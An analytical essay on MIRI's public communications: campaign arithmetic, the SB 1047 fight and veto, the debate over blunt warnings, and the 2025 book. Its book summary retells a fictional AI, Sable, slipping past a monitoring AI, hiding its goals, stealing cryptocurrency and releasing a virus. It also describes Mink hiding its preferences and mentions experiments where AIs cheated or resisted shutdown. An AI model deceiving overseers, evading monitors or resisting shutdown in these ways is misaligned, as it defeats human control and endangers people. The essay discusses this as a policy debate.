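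Someone with views like MIRI's might put the risk of extinction at 90% if governments do nothing and 20% if they agree to a halt, which makes *h* 70. If partial rules are useless, the candid campaign lowers the risk by 2.8 points and the moderate one by 0.7. If partial rules would cut the risk from 90% to 80%, the candid campaign lowers it by 4.4 points and the moderate one by 5.7. In the second case, this person should campaign for the rules, despite still expecting extinction and much preferring a halt.

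Someone else might put the risk at 10%, falling to 2% with a halt and 7% with partial rules. The candid campaign would then cut the risk by an average of 0.8 percentage points and the moderate one by about 1.6. If this person decided that partial rules did nothing, the candid campaign would again be better, cutting the risk by 0.32 points compared with 0.08. A high p(doom) therefore does not by itself favour candour. If each campaign's chances of securing a halt or partial rules stay the same, the choice depends on how much partial rules reduce the risk compared with a halt.

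Partial rules could also make a halt easier to reach. If they do nothing to reduce the risk directly but raise the chance of a later halt by ten percentage points, they are worth a tenth of *h*, and the moderate campaign comes out slightly ahead, by 0.060*h* to 0.056*h*. If politicians instead pass weak rules and think they have dealt with the problem, *r* could be negative, which favours candour. Historians could study how often large restrictions on a technology grew out of smaller ones, and how often lawmakers stopped at the smaller ones.

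MIRI's request for an off-switch shows that it values some steps short of a halt. An off-switch prevents nothing until someone uses it, but MIRI wants one because it would make a halt possible later. Incrementalists who ask for reporting rules or safety tests may be reasoning the same way. If so, they disagree with MIRI about which steps lead towards a halt, a smaller dispute than whether half-measures are worth anything.

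The chances in the table matter as much as *h* and *r*. If candour made a halt no more likely than moderation does, the candid campaign would lose its only advantage. The calculation also assumes that a halt helps. Matthew Barnett, who complained in a comment on the strategy that MIRI's theory cannot be tested, put the risk of extinction from AI this century at 10 to 20%. He thought a global pause would hardly reduce that risk and might well increase it, because enforcing the pause would concentrate so much power. On his view *h* is close to zero or negative, so even an honest campaign that won a halt would do little good or cause harm.

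### The case for moderation

Duleba's advisers thought a speaker could run out of credibility. A legislator may give an unfamiliar organisation one meeting. If its staff use that meeting to say that everyone will die, and the legislator dismisses them, they may not have access when an AI accident makes the legislator ready to listen. A group that has spent the intervening years giving useful advice on smaller matters will have access, and can then ask for stronger action.

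Some people in MIRI's own field shared the concern. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published in the same month as the strategy, participants commonly criticised the AI safety movement for putting people off with "weird or extreme views" and for advocating an unhelpful pause. They did not reach a consensus, though, and another common criticism was that the movement had long ignored policy as a way to make AI safe, a neglect MIRI was now trying to correct.

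Moderation also makes it easier to build a coalition. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* calls for common ground with people who oppose the concentration of wealth and power in a tiny elite, even if their reasons only partly overlap with those of people worried about extinction. It recommends that campaigners meet them in unions, churches and town halls. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recommends beginning with the public's right to a say in decisions that bind everyone. Campaigners can do both without lying, as long as they do not hide what they want or why.

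As an example of what such support can do, Leicht cites the defeat of a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which 99 US senators voted to strike out in 2025. He credits the defeat to popular opposition that politicians believed was genuine, voiced by figures such as the populist Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. He argues that the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed this opposition as manufactured if AI safety groups had visibly organised it beforehand.

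He also warns that the most visible campaigners will shape what outsiders think of the field, because few outsiders know its arguments in detail. Opponents can then use the campaigners' mistakes against researchers who had nothing to do with them. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses a more serious harm, a violent attack that some opponents of AI celebrated and AI safety insiders condemned. It argues that the attack may have been foreseeable, because a technical community sounded the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. This is a criticism of the order of events more than of the warning itself, and a single attack cannot show that a coalition would have prevented it.

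Leicht mainly opposes building a popular movement, which Duleba's team had decided not to do, although Leicht counts the 2025 book among the efforts he opposes. He also thinks a movement for AI safety would get stuck on outdated requests because useful rules change with the technology, unlike the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which had one large and lasting goal. This objection hardly applies to MIRI, since a worldwide halt is also that kind of goal. The danger to other people's credibility applies more strongly, since MIRI makes the most extreme request in the field.

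A commenter on the strategy also warned that blunt arguments online tend to harden opponents' views, and that the campaign could do more harm than good if those opponents persuaded even one government to stay out of a worldwide halt. The commenter advised MIRI to focus on raising the lowest level of concern in the population and worry less about the average. The advice suits MIRI's goal well, because the halt depends on the governments that are hardest to convince.

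### What MIRI was prepared to lose

Duleba accepted that people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it in the short term, but she expected it to keep its reputation for straight talk and a clear agenda. She thought speakers stay credible if they keep saying the same true thing, even to people who are not yet willing to hear it, whereas her advisers thought speakers lose credibility by sounding strange.

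Most of MIRI's researchers expected AGI in less than ten years, so a few years without invitations could use up much of the time MIRI thinks is left, but slowly building influence would use up the same years. Someone at MIRI argued in the comments that looking normal and gathering political capital is a strategy for particular situations, whereas AI seems to need unusually fast and drastic action by several countries at once. The disagreement about tactics comes largely from different views of how much time is left. The reader who had asked about the experts' advice expected AGI later than MIRI did and was less pessimistic, and therefore thought a risky approach was generally a bad idea.

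A comment on MIRI's January strategy update warned that apparent progress on alignment could destroy MIRI's credibility. A reader replied that if MIRI turned out to be wrong about alignment, people should trust it less on other subjects too, and someone at MIRI agreed. The person at MIRI also said that its public case did not rest on the difficulty of alignment alone, but that they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time. These answers are honest, but they do not help the moderate groups, which could lose credibility over a claim they never made.

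Duleba wrote that MIRI was new to communications and policy and was very likely making some mistakes.

### Is "everyone" the candid word?

Commenters on the strategy argued at length about whether MIRI met its own standard. One, who works full time on reducing AI risk, objected to the statement that misaligned AI "will kill everyone", arguing that an AI that had taken over the world might care about people very slightly, or might spare them as part of a bargain. Keeping humanity alive might take less than a millionth of its resources, so even a slight preference could be enough. The commenter estimated about a 20% chance of extinction after a complete takeover, and a 50% chance that more than a billion people would die or suffer something equally bad. The commenter added that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves did not seem firmly committed to the view that literally everyone would die.

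The commenter suggested saying that AI might violently take over the world. Duleba thought this sounded like the *Terminator* films, in which humans can still win, and she wanted to convey a total loss of control. She did not expect her audiences to be reassured by stranger possibilities, such as aliens buying stored scans of human brains, and did not want to spend "weirdness points" on them. Another commenter noted that she had just rejected the advice to save such points, and thought that people who leave something out because they do not trust the audience to reason about it are not straight shooters.

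Every short warning leaves things out, and most people would probably not feel deceived to learn that this one omitted the chance of an AI keeping a copy of their brain. They might feel deceived if MIRI thought it fairly likely that many people would live out their lives under AI rule. Someone at MIRI said he would not feel comfortable saying that AI will kill everyone if he gave even a 10% chance to some small human future, but he thought it far less likely than that. If MIRI changed its mind, he said, he would want it to change its message too, even if the new one was less forceful. By that standard, MIRI staff are being candid when they say "everyone", because they believe it, though the commenter who gave extinction a 20% chance could not honestly have said the same.

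### Being blunt and careful at once

Duleba had expected hiring to be hard. She wanted people who wrote extremely well, used only valid arguments and shared MIRI's perspective. She thought it was easier to explain the risk from AI to a good and careful writer than to teach great writing to someone who already agreed. One of the people MIRI hired had taught high school English for nineteen years. In December 2024 he described the job in *Communications in Hard Mode*, which he signed only as Mitch.

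Some of the rules he listed encourage bluntness. MIRI's writers avoid euphemism and academic phrasing, and speak up even if it makes them look less respectable. They ask for what they think is necessary, and never call for a halt in the hope of getting something smaller. Others encourage restraint. MIRI's writers do not repeat hearsay, use arguments they know to be weak, or hide their uncertainty. They want to sound exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants. They also avoid phrases that might stir up party loyalties, and plans that depend on a long chain of other people's reactions.

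The team found it hard to follow all of these rules at once. Mitch admitted that he was disappointed by how little it had published in his first six months, and wrote that the standard was so high that the staff themselves struggled to meet it. They were trying to stay precise while writing for people who would not work through dense passages full of precise terms.

Mitch also said that when MIRI wrote in an approachable and engaging way, the staff feared readers would suspect a sales pitch and look for hidden motives. If readers do react this way, they are as alert to manipulation as Duleba believed, but they cannot reliably tell an honest writer from a salesman. MIRI planned to experiment more in 2025 and to let its writers publish in their own voices, so that each could take responsibility for their own mistakes.

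The rule about uncertainty caused the most trouble. Mitch wrote that MIRI was "barely in the persuasion business at all" and was simply presenting the facts as it understood them. He put the claim that powerful AIs built with existing methods will pursue goals incompatible with human survival alongside the fact that water flows downhill, even though many AI researchers dispute the claim about AI. A reader who noticed the comparison could reasonably wonder how carefully MIRI had weighed its other claims.

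One commenter on Mitch's post argued that such certainty was damaging the whole movement's credibility. The commenter thought it would be more accurate to say that alignment might be very difficult and that nobody should build a superintelligence without a sound case that it is safe. If some experts put the risk at 99% and others at 1%, the commenter argued, the public needs to know only that experts disagree, which should be alarming enough.

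A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that "if we build it we all die" can be true even if alignment is not hard, as long as companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment. That seemed very likely to the employee, given how little the companies spend on alignment. The commenter expected the companies to become more serious as the danger came closer. The employee also said that MIRI speaks only for itself, and that anyone who wants an organisation to advocate a consensus view should help found one or encourage someone else to.

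That is a fair description of MIRI's role, but MIRI could state its own view and still mention, in one more sentence, how widely experts differ. Readers could then see which part of the warning is MIRI's own judgement.

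## The California bill SB 1047 and the dispute over speaking plainly to legislators

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most expensive AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares is friends with some of the people who helped draft the bill, and had advised making it much more explicit that AI threatens everyone with extinction. The finished bill did not do this. Soares and one of the drafters later drew opposite lessons from the veto, each seeing it as support for what they already believed about candour.

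### What the bill required

State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would at first have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, along with some expensively retrained versions of them.

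The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on that scale from an AI that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol, and be able to shut down the training and every copy under its control. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent that harm. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and a senior officer would sign an annual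 statement. Developers had to report safety incidents, such as the theft or escape of a model, to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones.

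SB 1047's shutdown rules were a small version of the off-switch MIRI was asking for. But they left companies in control of the switch and did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

### How Wiener changed it and Newsom vetoed it

The state Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (June 2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments to "clarify and strengthen" the bill. These added outside audits and removed an exemption for developers who could give reasonable assurance that their model would not have hazardous capabilities.

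Wiener made larger changes on 15 August, after talks with companies, academics and open-source developers. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener dropped the plan for a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and removed the threat of perjury charges for false safety statements. He limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. The bill no longer listed a full shutdown or the deletion of a model among the orders a court could make, although courts could still issue injunctions. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" over safety instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, this last change probably meant less rigour about safety and more legal certainty.

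Some of the August changes made the bill stricter by requiring developers to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions, and requiring auditors to follow binding rules. Many of the amendments followed suggestions from Anthropic, according to a TechCrunch report cited in IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought Wiener had weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly.

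The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, and the Senate then approved the final version 29 to 9. Opposition in the Senate had grown while Wiener was making concessions, but the concessions were not necessarily the cause. The bill had also become far better known, and its opponents had had the summer to campaign against it.

On 29 September Newsom vetoed the bill. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. Wiener replied in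 a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the governor was criticising the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

### How the backers described the danger

As the bill advanced, Wiener's office listed the same dangers in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*: chemical, nuclear and biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and "automated crime". In the second, Wiener called the bill a "light touch, commonsense measure". The bill's opening findings likewise mentioned weapons of mass destruction but not extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who supported the bill, said the risks called for "legislation with real teeth".

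Legislators heard about extinction, though not mainly from Wiener. The Assembly committee's analysis opened with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that people could lose control of AI, "potentially resulting in human extinction". The analysis repeated the phrase when it called the amended bill a strong framework for oversight. The Assembly passed the bill, so the mention of extinction did not stop it. But a bill whose own text said that AI may kill everyone would be a much stronger test of candour than a quotation in a committee paper.

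### How accurately Soares described the bill

In June 2025 Soares published *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which urged people who worry about AI, especially those who work in policy, to say what they actually believe. He described SB 1047 as a bill that "more-or-less required AI companies to file annual safety reports", and said the legislature had removed what little enforcement power its first drafts had.

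That leaves out most of the bill. Besides annual statements, it required audits and the ability to shut a model down, set penalties, and banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Wiener himself made the most important of the August concessions, although he did so to get the bill through the legislature. Soares was right that the bill's backers had not built their public case on extinction.

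Soares's argument depends on how modest the bill was, so it matters how the bill is described. He thought it almost suspicious that people who expected everyone to die would ask only for annual reports. A ban on releasing dangerous models fits that belief better, but it would not have satisfied MIRI, which thinks a sufficiently capable AI could hide its intentions during testing and might escape before its developer released it.

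### Two readings of one veto

The drafter took what happened to the bill as evidence that Soares's advice had been "dead wrong". The drafter thought the bill was just slightly too controversial and might have become law if its authors had watered it down a little more.

Soares concluded that politicians had not understood the bill's purpose. He cited Senator Ted Cruz, who had said regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who had said it would protect established technology companies from new competitors. Soares argued that they saw an attempt to restrict a normal young industry because nobody had made them see AI as a threat to everyone's life.

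Neither Cruz nor Vance had a vote on a California bill. State legislators passed it comfortably, and Newsom vetoed it while saying in his veto message that he took the danger seriously. He did not complain that the bill protected large companies. One of his objections was that it ignored smaller models, so he was not simply asking for something milder, as the drafter's reading would suggest. He may also have had reasons he left out of the message. One of the bill's sponsors blamed the technology industry's influence, and Buck, a commenter on Soares's post, thought lobbying by AI companies and investors had probably persuaded Newsom.

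Soares conceded that the veto could not settle his disagreement with the drafter, because both of their theories could explain it. If both theories gave the bill a 60% chance of failing, for example, then by Bayes's rule its failure should not change anyone's odds between them. The theories make different predictions only about bills that Newsom never received, one slightly milder than SB 1047 and one that openly mentioned extinction.

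In 2025 the legislature passed a milder bill, Wiener's SB 53, and Newsom signed it. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, it requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents. This fits the drafter's reading, though Soares did not claim that mild bills cannot pass. But SB 53 also carried out the recommendations of experts Newsom had convened, whereas Wiener had complained that the governor's office offered no such input on SB 1047 while there was still time to change it. Newsom may have wanted a milder bill, or he may have wanted one he had helped to shape.

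In the comments, Soares explained that he had wanted the bill's drafters to say that it addressed a looming danger described by scientists and industry leaders, and to design it for that purpose. He had not wanted the same bill with some talk of extinction and a few extra restrictions added. Buck objected that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it, but Soares named nobody. He recalled telling the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more good for the public conversation, though he admitted that hindsight might be affecting his memory.

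If Soares remembered correctly, he and the drafter judged the bill by different standards. The drafter wanted a law, while Soares wanted people to talk about extinction and wanted a law that would matter if it passed. He added that a different bill might have stood a better chance, since Newsom had vetoed the real one, but that reasoning supports a milder bill just as well.

Soares thought SB 1047 had not helped the public conversation and might have harmed it considerably. It may have turned Cruz and Vance against AI regulation and hardened the opposition of leading Democrats such as Newsom and Nancy Pelosi. He also suspected that it had left people believing both that nobody could mention extinction and be taken seriously and that annual reports would deal with the problem. Buck thought the bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, though it fell well short of what was needed.

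Another commenter questioned whether a modest request looks suspicious. People who want to end most carbon emissions also support solar subsidies, the commenter pointed out, and those subsidies attract politicians who would never agree to anything radical. A campaigner can ask for the large measure and back the small one too. This answers Soares's point about suspicion as long as the campaigner also says openly that the small measure is not enough. Wiener's office did not say so when it called SB 1047 common sense.

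### What Soares means by courage

Soares used "courage" to mean plainly naming what one thinks is the real problem, and his sense of "cowardice" also concerned the content of what people say. In a footnote, he imagined politely telling a senator that the senator need not agree, that he would discuss the evidence at any time, and that they could meanwhile work together where their interests overlapped. He accepted that people who seem arrogant or overconfident can cause a backlash.

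When readers found the idea unclear, Soares gave examples. He considered it courageous for people to say that the risk is not tiny and that AI is the listener's most likely cause of death, if they believe it. He also considered it courageous for someone at an AI company to admit that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence and that they are doing it only because they expect to do it better than the next person. He thought such a person's conduct might be a little cowardly, but not the admission.

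By his standard, someone who mainly fears superintelligence is being cowardly when they say that everyone can agree terrorists should not get bioweapons from AI. So is someone who thinks the danger is substantial but argues that even a very small chance of disaster deserves attention because so much is at stake. Both speakers believe something more alarming than what they say.

One reader noticed that the good examples used only "I" statements, while the bad ones told listeners what they had to agree with or care about. If the good examples work better, it might be partly because they leave people free to disagree. A fair experiment would have to vary the content and keep the grammar the same.

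Soares also told a story from a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but their boldest suggestion was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might start to wipe out humanity within as little as three years. Some people have told Soares that elected officials are probably just saying what their supporters want to hear. If the official meant it, the story shows that campaigners can underestimate their audience, but it is not evidence that blunt speech persuades anyone, since he was already more alarmed than the other guests had dared to sound.

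### The evidence from advance endorsements

Soares's main evidence came from advance readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he and Yudkowsky were about to publish. He and Yudkowsky had not softened its message, and readers responded much better than Soares had expected, though he also reported some poor responses.

| Whom they approached | What happened |
|---|---|
| About seven national security professionals | Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time |
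| People they could reach through distant acquaintances | Most gave a solid endorsement |
| Celebrities such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, by cold email | Few replied |
| Media personalities | Some said they don't really endorse books, and many of those offered an interview |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, though some praised the book in private |

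The national security result is striking, but it comes from only seven people, whom the book's promoters chose to ask. Even in a random sample, five out of seven would be consistent with a true rate of strong praise anywhere between about 29% and 96% (95% confidence interval). Soares was also unsure of the exact number, and thought the one person who had no time might have been politely uninterested.

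Nobody can calculate a success rate for the people reached through acquaintances. Soares said he remembered no failed attempts but had probably forgotten a few, and the table he had tried to keep "quickly devolved into chaos". Someone looking at a book cover can't tell whether five endorsements came from ten requests, which would show a receptive audience, or from a hundred, which would not. A mutual friend can also make a request harder to refuse, and people who dislike a book they have been asked to praise usually say nothing.

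MIRI's collection *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* shows that praise for the book did not always mean agreement with it. Jon Wolfsthal, formerly a senior arms control official at the White House, called the book a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, praised it but told readers they need not agree with its predictions or prescriptions. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubted that AI was heading towards human extinction but thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

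Soares concluded only that people are ready to hear about the danger if someone describes it bluntly, and an endorsement from a doubter such as Shanahan may be stronger evidence for that than one from a believer. But the national security figures MIRI named had all left the government posts it listed for them. Serving politicians, who vote on bills like SB 1047, have more to lose by praising such a book. MIRI found that many members of the legislative and executive branches, and their staff, declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private. Bluntness had won very little public commitment from the people whose support a halt would need most.

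A LessWrong curator who featured Soares's post found its argument "only moderately convincing". The curator suspected that a lot of effort had gone into getting strong quotations rather than representative ones, and wanted experiments on which kinds of rhetoric work with which audiences. Soares told another reader that the endorsements would have surprised him even if his team had picked only the very best, because a book like this usually can't get any that good. His reply is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks no respected person would endorse such a message, but it is little evidence of how a typical legislator would respond.

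### What the drafter made of the endorsements

Soares had been asking the drafter which endorsements would most impress people in Washington. As the endorsements came in, the drafter said they were "slightly breaking" the drafter's model of the Overton window. Soares took this as a sign that there might finally be clearer evidence in favor of courage.

The drafter was still not sure that SB 1047 should have been more courageous, since the fact that courage had worked in 2025 did not mean it would have worked in 2023. A commenter with experience of government circles agreed that times had changed. While working on a report written mostly in 2023, the commenter had met strong resistance behind the scenes to printing the words "extinction" and even "AGI". The commenter thought that pushing too far could do harm then, but no longer in 2025.

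Buck thought the Overton window had since shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. If so, the endorsements show mainly that Soares and Yudkowsky had written their book at a good time, and a cautious book might also have done better than it would have two years earlier. Soares replied that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place before some of the AI releases that later made the subject urgent in Washington. He credited the shift partly to experiments in which AI systems cheated or resisted shutdown, and partly to people who had spent years describing the danger to members of Congress. Both could be partly right, and the endorsements alone cannot show how much of the shift came from AI's progress and how much from advocacy.

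Soares also tended to read ambiguous signs as good ones. When Senator Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast how likely it was that killer robots would annihilate humanity, some of Soares's friends noticed that Cruz sounded dismissive, but Soares was pleased that he had raised the subject at all. Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, said he did not know whether the United States could pause if AI were getting out of control, because China might not pause too. Friends took this to mean that Vance was intent on a race, but Soares thought he was engaging with the real problem. Soares acknowledged that such evidence was hard to read.

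### Shame, confidence and contested claims

Several readers agreed with Soares that people should not sound ashamed of their beliefs. One strongly endorsed this advice despite disagreeing with him about much else, including the claim in the book's title. This reader thought each speaker should find a position they can state with confidence, even if it might only be that AI poses a real threat to human survival and society should do more about it. Another reader had often sounded ashamed when talking about the danger, and had rarely or never got a good response.

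Buck agreed about shame but objected to the advice, in the original version of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, to share concerns "as if they're obvious and sensible". He argued that listeners who don't find a claim obvious will wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots or doesn't know how many people disagree, and will find it harder to say they are not convinced. He recommended stating concerns plainly and signalling which are harder to accept. He finds it easier to persuade people that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take what belongs to them.

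Soares answered that speakers should consider what their listeners believe, and that nobody should pretend to find something obvious. He later changed the line to advise people to remember how straightforward and widely supported the key points are. He had meant that people who argue among themselves about whether the risk is 25% or 90% sound hesitant when an official asks them about it. They forget to say that companies are recklessly building something they do not understand, which both sides believe. He also thought that people in policy wrongly treat their own view as fringe.

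Buck doubted that arguments about percentages had much to do with it. He said the people he knew who had worked on SB 1047 would readily call it ridiculous that AI companies faced no constraints that might reduce extreme risks. Soares found even that sentence cowardly. He wrote that someone who sees a car speeding towards a cliff shouts "stop" and does not talk about "gravity risks". He also wrote that a vague phrase lets the speaker treat the risk as tiny one day and large the next.

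But some people who worry about AI can't honestly call for a stop. One commenter put the risk at about 25% and thought a badly designed halt could make many possible futures worse. The commenter argued that leftists in Iran had been right to say the Shah's regime should end, but that a great deal depended on what replaced it. Another reader replied that people with this view often tell outsiders that stopping is naive, without adding that they would stop if they knew how to do it well. The commenter admitted sometimes making that mistake and promised to say more often, "obviously I wish people just wouldn't do this".

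Geoffrey Miller extended Soares's objection to SB 1047 from legislation to moral judgement. He argued that if campaigners say AI companies are endangering everyone's children but will not call the people who work there evil, nobody will believe they mean it. The discussion soon turned to comparisons with the Nazis. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, who took the risk seriously and had already ordered the book, wrote that such comparisons did not make him want to talk to the people making them. Soares, who was moderating the discussion, accepted that it was relevant to ask whether keeping quiet about a perceived evil shows a lack of courage, but he tried to steer people away from arguing about whether AI workers are evil.

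In the same thread, someone who had spent about a year at PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, described trying the indirect approach. The campaigner had expected people who joined for other reasons to come to care about extinction later. But when the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody took it up, and campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The campaigner now wanted extinction at the centre of everything PauseAI did, but gave no figures for how many people the blunter message had recruited.

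## The 2025 book: how it states the risk and how it was promoted

On 16 September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Little, Brown and Company. Duleba's team had been considering a short book for general readers since 2024, and MIRI centred its 2025 work on this one. Soares announced it that May in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, calling it "our big push to get the world onto a different track". He wrote that many people were alarmed about AI but worried about sounding alarmist, and he hoped the book would get them talking.

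### Who the book is for

The book is about 60,000 words long. Soares tested drafts on people who knew nothing about the subject, and left the arguments that interest informed sceptics to an online supplement. One reader of his announcement disliked this approach, because the announcement quoted praise from MIRI's own staff but mentioned no knowledgeable critic who had read the draft. Another commenter guessed that more than a hundred people with varied views had read and commented on the draft, and said the book was not the place for insiders' disputes about the exact probability of doom.

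The supplement has a web page for each chapter. *Resources for Introduction* says that the book contains the whole core argument, and that the web pages answer common questions and add background. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect anyone to read the pages from end to end. MIRI credits its communications team with assembling them, including Mitch, the former English teacher who had described the job in 2024. Its Technical Governance Team, which studies how governments could carry out a halt, helped write a draft treaty for the site. Putting this material online keeps the book short, but people who read only the book may never see MIRI's answers to the harder objections.

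A reader who had not followed AI closely asked why MIRI would wait four months to release the book if the threat was imminent, and offered to read a digital copy that day. A MIRI employee replied that the publisher was already working about as fast as the industry can, and that a more typical schedule would have taken another 3 to 20 months. MIRI could have put the whole text online months earlier, but it expected a much smaller audience if it published the book itself, and it also wanted a conventional media tour. The employee said the wait was a real drawback.

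A commercially published book may also reassure readers that other people take the subject seriously. One commenter pointed out that people constantly hear claims that would change everything if true, from conspiracy theories to health scares. They can't check them all, so they sensibly wait until people around them act as if a claim matters. Someone who helped with the drafts said the aim was to make readers feel that their neighbours and political leaders could understand the argument too.

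### From Mink to Sable to a treaty

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) describes a book in three parts. The first part explains why AI is dangerous, and mostly concerns how an AI could come to want something its makers never intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with human evolution. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but it produced a messy set of drives, such as hunger, lust and a desire for status. Nobody who knew only what evolution had selected for could have predicted that people would use contraception or join celibate religious orders.

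The book applies this to Mink, an imaginary chatbot whose makers train it to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink puts people in cages and forces them to chat with it day and night. Yudkowsky and Soares call this version unrealistically simple and add complications. If Mink prefers artificial chat partners to human ones, it has no use for people and kills them. It might get more satisfaction from strings of nonsense text than from any real conversation, much as opioids can affect a person more strongly than any worthwhile activity. It might even prefer angry partners to happy ones, for reasons nobody could have foreseen. While Mink is still weak, it hides these preferences because its makers reward it for seeming to want good conversations.

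The middle part is a story about an AI called Sable, which Yudkowsky and Soares offer only as an example of how a disaster might happen. A company lets Sable work on hard mathematical problems with all its chips at once, which makes it much smarter. The company has told Sable not to improve itself and has set a smaller AI to watch its reasoning, but Sable drifts into a way of thinking that the smaller AI doesn't recognise. It makes sure its new aims carry over into the weaker version that the company sells to the public. Copies of that version find each other, steal cryptocurrency, rent computing power and recruit human helpers.

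Sable then releases a virus that causes what seems like a mild cold and, a month later, an average of twelve different cancers. Sable still needs people to keep the data centres running, so it does not kill everybody at once, unlike the AI in Yudkowsky's 2022 illustration. Desperate for cures, people give it enormous amounts of computing power and let AI run more and more of the economy. Sable puts off making itself superintelligent until it has enough computing power to work out how to keep a smarter version loyal to Sable's aims. After that, automated factories or microscopic machines let it manage without humans, and people die either because it kills them or because its industry makes the Earth uninhabitable.

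In the last part of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares ask governments for a treaty against further progress in AI. Inspectors would monitor every large collection of AI chips, and people without a licence could own only a few, perhaps fewer than ten. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient algorithms, which would let people train dangerous systems on ever fewer chips. Countries would enforce the treaty by the usual means of arms control and, as a last resort, by bombing a rogue state's data centres, even if that state threatened nuclear war. Yudkowsky had asked for much the same in TIME. Duleba had since called the wording of the airstrike sentence in that article a mistake, but Yudkowsky and Soares kept the demand and gave it a prominent place in the book.

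They expect the ban to last for decades and suggest using the time to enhance human intelligence. They ask people in power to say publicly that they are open to such a treaty, so that no country has to fear stopping alone. They say everyone else can talk to friends and colleagues, report on the subject, protest and vote.

### What the central sentence claims

MIRI (2025) repeated the book's central sentence in a fundraising appeal. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and with "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." They add that they do not mean this as hyperbole.

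The title leaves out the condition about techniques and understanding. Taken literally, it implies that nobody could ever build a superintelligence and survive. MIRI doesn't believe this and isn't asking for a permanent ban.

How much the sentence covers depends largely on the word "remotely". A commenter on another LessWrong post argued that whoever builds a superintelligence will use the techniques of that time, so an estimate based on present techniques could greatly overstate the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares's wording partly allows for this, since an improved version of today's training is still something like it. But the sentence doesn't specify how much methods would have to improve before it stopped applying, so someone who expects large advances in alignment could accept it and still expect to live.

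The sentence also gives no percentage. "Will die" sounds certain, but Yudkowsky and Soares go on to call it the most direct extrapolation from what people know today, and extinction the "default outcome". Those descriptions allow that the extrapolation could fail or that people could change the default. One commenter on Soares's announcement took the title to express about 90% confidence, and reported that fewer than 1% of the AI researchers in a large survey were that confident of extinction. The commenter thought "If anyone builds it, we lose control" would be easier to defend. That title would also cover a future in which AI took over and let some people live, a possibility that critics had accused Duleba of leaving out in 2024. Another reader thought nobody could describe the danger without sounding alarmist, and that a clear title in plain English was the next best thing.

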